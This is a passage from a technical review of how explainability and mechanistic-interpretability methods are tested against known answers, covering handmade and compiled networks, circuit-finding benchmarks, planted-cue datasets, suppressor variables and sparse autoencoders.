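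DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 on the uncertainty network led to the discovery that Captum, a popular library of explainers, departed from the original DeepLIFT paper. The paper recommends explaining the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, then subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes, so that a feature that raises every score equally gets exactly 0. Captum did the subtraction only when a user explained the probabilities, not the scores. Explaining the scores reduced the error from 62.9 to 0.991, and adding the subtraction reduced it to 0.

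On networks trained on the same data, the faulty version had an error of 0.002, one of the best results. Someone who tested only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

### An image network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to images. Their main network finds which of several colours covers the most pixels. It starts by recognising exact whole numbers:

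$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 when $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N$ is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the unit for the colour $(R,G,B)$ computes

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big),$$

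which is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers add up the matching pixels for each colour. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many weights as a small standard image network. Every coloured pixel matters equally. Pixels of the target colour count for the answer, and those of the other colours count against it.

The tests compared each explainer's map of important pixels with the correct one, using the F1 score, which combines how many highlighted pixels are relevant with how many relevant pixels are highlighted. An explainer passed if it scored at least 0.5. Most of the results depended on a setting that a user has to choose:

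- Integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey, but failed with black, the usual default. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image, also needed the true background.
- LIME first divides an image into regions. It passed with two of three programs for doing this and failed with the third.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.
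- GradCAM and IBA, which work from internal activations, passed when scored only on pixels that counted for the answer, against a blurred version of the correct map.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check tests that add or delete pixels and measure how the output changes. To imitate the unreliable predictions that Rahnama had warned about, they added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the count. They then ranked the explainers with three of these tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer.

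| Test | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours disturb the count |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Even without the disturbance, the insertion test was a poor guide to the correct ranking, and with it the test's ranking was practically unrelated to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues designed the disturbance themselves, so the size of the drop is little evidence about trained networks, but the result does show that Rahnama's objection can matter in practice.

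### Compiling a program into a transformer

Attributions show which inputs matter, while mechanistic interpretability aims to find the algorithm inside the network. This usually means looking for a circuit, which *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines as the part of the network that causes a specific behaviour. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each position in a text. Attention heads move information between positions, and small networks called MLPs process each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their results to it.

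A researcher can test a proposed circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations everywhere else in the network and checking whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. The wrong circuit might also pass this test, so checking the method that found the circuit requires knowing the right one.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a program into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Instructions that change each value separately become MLPs. For each position, a "select" instruction marks which positions to read from, and an "aggregate" instruction averages the values there. Together, these two instructions become an attention head.

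Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the letters lead to a variable `is_x` (1 for "x", 0 for anything else), and `is_x` leads to the fraction.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates `is_x` into an MLP and the average into an attention head.
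4. It assigns these blocks to layers, in an order that makes each result available when a later block needs it.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. Because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, the model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

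Trained transformers do not reserve a dimension for each variable. To make the compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The fraction model needed only six dimensions to work about as well as before. The compression discarded the letters "a", "b" and "c", which the task does not need.

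A compressed sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compiled model stores a number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the compressed model exactly, even though training had changed only one matrix and had penalised differences between the two models in every layer.

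### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a new transformer and constraining it to use the compiled model's circuit. It assigns each head or MLP in that circuit to a part of the new network in the same layer. The new network also has extra heads with no assigned role.

The training uses interchange interventions, which run a network on a base input but replace one part's activation with the value it has on a second input, the source. If the same swap always gives the same output in the compiled model and the new network, the new network's part plays the role it was assigned. Researchers had already trained networks this way.

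The earlier method never swaps the parts without a role, so it can miss effects of those parts that cancel out. Suppose the network should compute $3x+2$, and the assigned part does so, but one spare part adds $x$ and another subtracts it. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the assigned part correctly gives 14. Swapping the first spare part gives $5+4-1=8$, when the answer should still be 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore use strict interchange intervention training, which also swaps the spare parts and penalises any change in the output. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when nothing has been swapped.

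The 16 main networks were trained until they passed every swap on the validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 of which follow compiled programs. The last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in the language model GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Without the strict penalty, parts outside the circuit often changed the output. With the penalty, they had little effect when the researchers replaced activations with those from another input or with averages, but replacing activations with zeros revealed effects outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

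### What circuit-finding methods recovered

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare methods that decide which connections, or edges, belong to the circuit. ACDC swaps activations on one edge after another and keeps those that matter. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each swap from gradients, which is much faster, and a variant adds integrated gradients. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour.

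ACDC ranked the true edges significantly better than plain EAP or either version of subnetwork probing did. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but with only 16 networks the test could easily miss a real difference.

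The gradient methods may have scored low partly because of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained them until every swap succeeded. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark that scores circuits by how faithfully they represent a model's behaviour, reports that attribution and mask-training methods do best.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) breaks down the errors on the same 16 networks by type. For three methods, including both versions of EAP, between 72 and 81 per cent of the errors were missed true edges, so omissions are a greater concern than false inclusions in the circuits these methods find. EAP with integrated gradients missed an average of 1.65 edges per network.

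In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a second neural network to recognise circuits from examples with known answers. They tried to add 30 compiled programs to the benchmark, but only eight of the resulting networks passed their check. On 16 held-out networks, the median AUC for finding true edges was 0.946. It was still 0.926 when the recogniser could not pass information between edges, so most of its success came from features of the individual parts. A recogniser trained on networks made in this way may also be learning patterns left by the training method, which ordinary transformers would not have. Tan, Maynard and colleagues limit their conclusions to such networks.

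Knowing the program also lets researchers test descriptions of what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 84 circuits and 163 labelled parts. Each label comes from the variable that the part implements in the original program.

### Whether handmade networks resemble learned ones

Most weights in a compiled transformer are zero, and its variables never share dimensions. *TracrBench* (2024) describes its 121 compiled transformers as suitable for testing methods but not for developing them, because their weights differ so much from trained ones. A method tuned on such models could come to rely on the zeros. Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on compiled models a minimum requirement.

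Having many zero weights does not by itself make a network unnatural, since trained networks can have them too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes transformers trained with most weights forced to zero, in which the remaining weights formed compact, readable circuits. However, these networks learned their own algorithms, so there is no known algorithm to check an explanation against.

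The semi-trained networks in InterpBench address the objection better. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network. They also removed the parts that ACDC excluded at various thresholds and measured each network's remaining accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the semi-trained networks behaved more like ordinarily trained ones than the compiled models did.

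Even with realistic weights, each of these networks is very small and performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing doubts about whether results on synthetic benchmarks transfer to naturally trained transformers.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks will not give faithful circuits in the largest language models either. This is plausible if the method misses edges in a tiny network with ordinary gradients, but less convincing if it fails because the gradients are unusually small. A failure is evidence against a method in general only if its cause would also be present in a trained network. The XAI-Units results are consistent with this, since gradient methods did worse on the handmade conflict network than on trained ones.

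Such networks may become easier to make. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), AI agents write the weights directly, without a compiler or a special programming language.

### Different algorithms for the same function

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that the function a network learns does not determine the algorithm inside it, so a test cannot avoid all these doubts just by using an ordinary trained network. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. The networks represented each number as a point on a circle, then used one of two algorithms to add the numbers.

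The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as moving three hours past 10 o'clock gives 1 o'clock. This requires multiplication, because $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and attention can multiply. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the nearest line, which requires absolute values but no multiplication.

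The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ a different score. For inputs $a$ and $b$, with $w$ setting the spacing of the numbers around the circle,

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the Pizza algorithm cannot determine their sum. Networks overcome this by using several circles with different spacings.

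Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in a network whose attention was fixed and so could not multiply. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. A network with ordinary attention followed the Clock pattern. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks learned neither.

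Two later papers dispute how different the algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of neurons together across hundreds of circuits and concludes that the two architectures implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations.

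These findings are compatible if the papers describe the networks at different levels of detail. The networks may share one algorithm when described in terms of remainders, but the scores still differ measurably, and a circuit that multiplies in an attention head has different edges from one that computes absolute values in an MLP. A benchmark that scores edges would need a separate answer key for each circuit.

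A network may have more than one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The networks were small enough to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and more than one algorithm passed every interchange intervention.

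This is a problem for InterpBench, which counts a network as following a circuit because it passes such interventions. A method could lose points for finding a different circuit that also passes them all. The strict penalty should reduce the problem by making the parts outside the circuit irrelevant to the output, but the parts inside it could still fit a second description.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that learns several explicit programs for the same task, then uses strict interchange training to build different networks for each program, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads. These networks can be used to test an explainer, which should give matching accounts of networks that share a program and different accounts of networks that share only the task.

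## Networks trained on designed data

Many researchers avoid the unusual weights of compiled and handmade networks by designing only the data. They train an ordinary network on it and score explanation methods against the design. They must then show that the network learned to rely on the features the design made important, because otherwise the scores compare explanations with the structure of the data rather than with what the network computes.

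### High accuracy as evidence

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested heat maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. They drew six kinds of shape (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) in random colours, sizes, angles and positions on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on test images with new backgrounds. The researchers concluded that the networks relied on the shapes, and they used each shape's pixels as the correct heat map.

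The accuracy shows that the networks used the shapes, since guessing from the background would be right only about one time in six, but it doesn't show that they used every pixel of a shape. A network can distinguish a filled square from a filled circle by the corners alone. Domeniconi and colleagues score heat maps by cosine similarity, so a map that correctly marks only the corners, say a tenth of the shape, scores 0.32, while one that marks the whole shape and an equal area of irrelevant background scores 0.71. Distinguishing an empty circle from a filled one also requires using the pixels inside the outline, which are background in an empty circle, yet Domeniconi and colleagues count any credit to the background as an error.

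Domeniconi and colleagues also used this answer key to test which scores can be trusted on real photographs, where nobody knows the correct map, so mistakes in the key affect their results too. Average Drop, a popular score, agreed least with the key. It measures how much confidence the network loses when the unmarked parts of an image are hidden, so a map that marks everything gets a perfect score. The score that agreed best was their own, ARCC, which combines measures of how stable and how small the map is with ROAD, an existing score based on disturbing pixels in order of importance. On a second dataset with a different kind of answer key, ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone. ARCC favors small maps, and some of the shapes in the first dataset are very small, which may explain part of its lead there.

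*XAI-TRIS* (2023) also uses the location of planted shapes as the correct answer. Its shapes are tetrominoes, the four-square pieces in Tetris. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that in tests with tetrominoes, explainers did not mark the shapes consistently and sometimes did worse than edge detectors, which find outlines without using the network. This result counts against the explainers, but it also means that a method can score well on such a test without explaining the network.

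Accuracy is even weaker evidence of which cue a network uses when two cues predict the label, as with the network from Zhang and colleagues that ignored the objects in the centre. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found the same problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. The background always matched the animal and was supposed to be the correct explanation, but networks trained on those images could reach high accuracy by using the animal, the background, or both.

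### Forcing a network to use a planted cue

Zhou and colleagues solved this by changing the labels. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. Then they altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image that was now positive. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

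$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

With $r=0.5$, the original labels give no information about the new ones, so a network that doesn't use the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 50 per cent. The chance that such a network would get 190 of 200 test images right is less than one in $10^{40}$, so a network with 95 per cent accuracy almost certainly uses the watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, using watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Seventy networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Heat maps for these networks should have placed nearly all the credit within the altered area, but none of the five explainers consistently put it there. SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent of the credit in areas that covered 40 per cent of the image on average.

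Zhou and colleagues also scored images without the watermark, because a network can classify an image as negative from the watermark's absence. The correct area is the same whether or not the watermark is present. Explainers were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people most need help with the faint ones. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that explanations depend on how prominent a feature is rather than how useful it is for the task.

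In a similar test on beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues assigned labels at random and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified over 97 per cent correctly. Some people read a network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, so a reader could not have told from the weights that the classification depended entirely on the articles. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better. But when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, these models also selected some articles from the other half.

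The method works best when the original labels are completely scrambled. If they keep some of their meaning, a network can combine the planted cue with the original features, and Zhou and colleagues can give only a lower limit on the cue's share of the attribution.

Even with scrambled labels, a network may benefit from using pixels outside the altered area. For example, comparing a patch of a photograph with its surroundings can help the network detect whether someone has brightened the patch, although the surroundings alone carry no information about the label.

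### Planting a change in real tabular data

When Tan and colleagues doubled bicycle rentals at certain temperatures, a bump also appeared in the curve for the closely correlated "feeling temperature". They ran a second experiment with humidity, whose strongest correlation with any other feature was only 0.346. They raised the label by 1 wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and distilled it again. They report that the new humidity curve showed the change.

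Adding a constant also makes a better test than doubling. If $f$ is the unknown function behind the original labels, adding 1 to the labels over a range of humidity gives $f$ plus a step of height 1. The best additive approximation changes by exactly that step, so a tester knows how the two curves should differ without knowing either of them. Doubling the labels within a range of temperatures adds $f$ itself there, so the correct change is unknown and includes interactions between temperature and everything else that affects rentals. Part of the bump in "feeling temperature" might therefore be correct. Adding a constant at certain temperatures would show how much of the bump comes from the correlation between the two temperature features.

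The pneumonia experiment built its known structure into the network's inputs, and the distilled curves recovered the experts' ranges. A network that receives only a range, such as "normal" or "mildly raised", cannot respond to differences within that range, however badly it has learned the task. This part of the structure is therefore certain to be present after training, whereas a network may fail to learn structure that was added by changing the labels.

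### Scoring against the true function when the network is often wrong

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared explainers on three artificial tasks with 20 features, 14 or 15 of them dummies. Each dataset had 5,000 rows and three classes. In the interaction task, the classes have the scores

$$s_0 = x_0x_1 + x_2, \qquad s_1 = x_3x_4 + x_5, \qquad s_2 = x_0x_3 + x_1x_4,$$

and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correct attribution comes from the true score of the winning class. It is the slope in each feature multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, without the sign and as a share of the total.

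The networks were 92 per cent accurate on the linear task, 85 per cent on a task with squares and sines, and 84 per cent on the interaction task. Katakam scores explanations only on correctly classified rows, because the network may have used other features where it was wrong. But the same weights produce the right and wrong predictions. The networks also classified every training row correctly, including those whose noisy labels contradict the true scores, so they must have learned something besides the true function. The dummies would have helped them tell those rows apart.

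Katakam attributes the missing accuracy to label noise, but a rough calculation suggests that noise is only part of the cause. If the features are independent with a variance of 1, each score in the interaction task has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The noise should then change the winning class in about 10 per cent of rows, but the network was wrong in 16 per cent.

The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct attributions and the share of credit that went to dummies. AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method.

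| Explainer | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: credit to dummies | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: credit to dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 7% | 0.534 | 40% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 17% | 0.230 | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 16% | 0.466 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 25% | 0.432 | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 30% | 0.431 | 54% |

The answer key is essentially gradient times input, computed on the true function. Gradient times input therefore computes the right quantity for the network, and its low scores must come from differences between the network's class scores and the true ones. If it gives more than half of the credit to dummies, the network itself is sensitive to small changes in them at those points.

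AGOP-IxG starts from the same gradient but multiplies it by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the whole training set and keeps only the strongest directions. This removes many of the network's peculiarities at a single row. The explanation moves closer to the true function, which raises its benchmark score, but it becomes a less accurate guide to whether the network relies on a dummy. On two real datasets, Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their averages and retrained the network. The five methods hardly differed, and AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset. Katakam points out that this test measures an overall ranking of the features, whereas AGOP-IxG is meant for single predictions.

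The answer key is also flawed, because it would count a feature as relevant even if the feature had the same weight in all three scores. Such a feature would never affect the label, which depends only on the differences between the scores, so a network could ignore it and still classify perfectly.

OpenXAI and XAI-Bench, a similar collection of tests, also take feature importance from the process that generates the data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) object that importance defined without the network may not match what the network does. Katakam's results support the objection. Knowing the input distribution still helps, because a tester can use it to calculate the trained network's own observational Shapley values.

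### Removing parts of a bird

Another approach is to measure what each part of the input does to the trained network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built a dataset of 50,500 computer-drawn birds for this purpose. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, which come in several versions, and each of the 50 species is one combination of versions. The importance of part $S_j$ in image $x$ is the drop in the network's score for the species when the part is missing:

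$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Hesse and colleagues redrew the bird without the part, so the background shows through, to avoid the unfamiliar pictures that Rahnama objected to in deletion tests. They also removed up to five parts at random from half of the training images and trained the network to accept every species that matched the remaining parts.

They then calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between an explainer's importance scores for the parts and the measured drops, and reported $(1+\rho)/2$, averaged over the test images. On this scale, 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. The table gives the results for four explainers on two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer.

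| Explainer | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| GradCAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that explainers are better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. They used a version of LIME that only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so it had no ranking to score. Their results give it a score of 0, which for a method that ranks parts would mean exactly the reverse order. LIME was among the better methods in the tests that only measured whether a method found the important parts.

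Removing one part at a time can underestimate the importance of parts that duplicate each other. Zhou and colleagues give the example of OR with both inputs at 1, where removing either input leaves the output unchanged, so both seem useless. The birds have a great deal of this duplication. Their parts allow 2,592 combinations, from which Hesse and colleagues drew 50 species at random. With so few species, a bird's remaining parts still match only one species about 96 per cent of the time when its eyes are removed, and about 86 per cent when its tail is removed. A perfect classifier would usually be just as certain after losing any one part. The measured drops are real properties of the trained network, but the design gives little basis for predicting which should be largest. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes each part separately.

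### Whether removal tests favour explainers that remove things

RISE was the best of the four explainers only on the transformer, even though the test might have given it an unfair advantage. The correct answer was the effect of removing something, and RISE also works by removing things. It covers random areas of an image many times and gives each pixel the average output of the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. GradCAM and integrated gradients, which don't cover any of the image, were best on the other two networks.

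Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted the birds into two other kinds of data and tested nine explainers. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They then converted each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre at each point. For both kinds of data, they removed a part from the original bird and measured the change in the network's output.

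For tabular data, they used three features with 101 possible values between 0 and 1 and labelled a row positive if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

Here "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step (0.01). The table shows how much each explainer's distribution of importance overlapped with the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match. T-SHAP estimates Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and LORE fits a decision tree around the input.

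| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient's score of 0.980 follows almost directly from the definition of the correct answer as the change in output over a step of 0.01, which is very nearly the slope divided by 100. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP measure each feature's contribution from a baseline of 0, which can be very different from the slope. At $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=x_3=0.8$, the slopes of the weighted sum give $x_1$ 80 per cent of the importance. The contributions measured from 0 give $x_1$ only 30 per cent and $x_2$ the most,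 at 47 per cent. A method that measured those contributions perfectly would have an overlap of only 0.50 with the slopes at this point. The scores of 0.60 to 0.64 are therefore poor evidence that these three methods are inaccurate.

On silhouettes, the explainers that remove parts of the image had no advantage by this measure. On a second measure, which checks whether relevant pixels get higher values than randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.93 and Kernel SHAP 0.85, while the others scored between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the two high scores to a program that LIME and Kernel SHAP used to divide the image into regions first, which separated the bird from the background.

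The time series cannot settle the question because all five explainers tested on them work by altering the input. The network was right only about 63 per cent of the time, but this does not matter because, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, the answer key describes the network itself. A more serious problem is that removing a part changes the length of the outline, which can shift every later point to a new position in the series. The measured effect of removing a wing may therefore include the effect of this shift.

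The results suggest that an explainer scores better when it makes nearly the same comparison as the answer key, as the gradient does in the tabular test. Belonging to the same family of methods as the key helps much less. A tester could avoid this problem with the birds, because their five removable parts allow only 32 combinations. The tester could draw all 32 and calculate the exact Shapley value of each part for the trained network, so that Shapley-based explainers had their own answer key. With Shapley values, each input in the OR example would get half the credit instead of none.

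### Features that improve predictions without being related to the label

Like background pixels and dummies, suppressor variables carry no information about the label, but they improve predictions, so it seems less clear that they deserve no credit. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can judge a patient's reading better if it knows the patient's age.

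Their mathematical example has a label $Y$ that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. $X_2$ is independent of the label, but it reveals part of the noise in $X_1$. The best linear classifier subtracts that part, using weights in the proportion

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

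When the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size. The classifier is right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent using $X_1$ alone.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for what popular methods return on a two-feature problem of this kind, and most of the methods assigned some importance to the suppressor, $X_2$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same in experiments. Haufe and colleagues' list of such methods includes LIME, integrated gradients, partial dependence, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP.

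Zhou and colleagues say that any reliance on a feature independent of the label harms performance. This is true of their own example, a white border added to random images, but not of suppressors such as $X_2$. It is probably also false of the surroundings of a brightened patch.

### Whether crediting a suppressor is an error

Haufe and colleagues propose that, for most purposes, a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. Otherwise a doctor might reject a good model because it seems to base its diagnosis on age, or a researcher might report a nonexistent link between age and the disease. Someone looking for a treatment might also try to change a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

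Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want explanations to reflect what the model actually uses, even if it relies on misleading correlations. By that standard, leaving out $X_2$ would be the error, because the classifier uses it and loses ten percentage points of accuracy without it.

A second example from Haufe and colleagues shows the conflict more clearly. Let $X_1 = Y - X_2$, with $X_2$ independent of the label $Y$. The model $X_1 + X_2$ then recovers the label exactly. Suppose $Y$ and $X_2$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When $Y$ is 0.5 and $X_2$ is 1.5, $X_1$ is −1, and the interventional Shapley values are −1 for $X_1$ and 1.5 for $X_2$. Even the observational values, which account for correlations between the features, are 0 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$, so all the credit goes to the feature that is unrelated to the label.

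Haufe and colleagues point out that changing $X_2$ in the real world would not change the model's output, because $X_1$ would change by the opposite amount. But changing only the entry for $X_2$ in the table would change the output one for one, and many explainers make this kind of change.

The same data can also come from a target function like those in earlier tests. If two normal features have variances of 2 and 1 and a correlation of −0.71, and the label is $x_1 + x_2$, every combination of values is exactly as likely as before, and the trained network would be the same. A tester who started from this formula would count $x_2$ as part of the correct answer and mark down any explainer that ignored it. A tester can't tell from the data or the network alone whether $x_2$ belongs in the correct answer, and also has to know how the data arose and what the explanation is for.

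*cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore argues that measuring importance requires causal knowledge. In both of Haufe's examples, $X_1$ is a collider, meaning it depends on both the label and another source of variation. $X_2$ is not informative about the label on its own, but becomes informative once the value of $X_1$ is known.

Requiring every credited feature to be associated with the label is too strict as a general rule. If two inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither is associated with their XOR, yet together they determine it. Under this rule, an explanation could not credit either input.

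*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method that reduces the credit given to suppressors. The method starts from a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and converts the weights into a description of how the features vary with the output. For a linear model, this amounts to replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example where $X_1 + X_2$ recovers the label, the weights of 1 and 1 become 1 and 0.

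PatternLocal consistently did better than other explainers on *XAI-TRIS*. That benchmark penalizes explainers for crediting suppressors, so the result does not show that PatternLocal describes the network more accurately. Reporting both numbers for $X_2$ would be more informative than reporting either alone, because the weight of 1 shows that the model uses the feature and the covariance of 0 shows that the feature is unrelated to the output.

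## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic features

In the tests described so far, the features were inputs, such as columns of a table or parts of a picture. Researchers also look for features in a network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Unlike compiled transformers, trained networks seem to store many more features than they have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

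A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers interpret each direction as a feature, such as "this text is in French". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application, reported that these features consistently got higher interpretability scores than those from baseline methods. But nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers could not tell from the scores whether the SAE had found them.

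### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation $a$ and computes a strength $f_j$ for each learned direction $w_j$, and the decoder adds the directions up again:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = \sum_j f_j w_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The strengths are called latents. There are usually many more latents than dimensions, but only a few should be above zero at once. Training minimises

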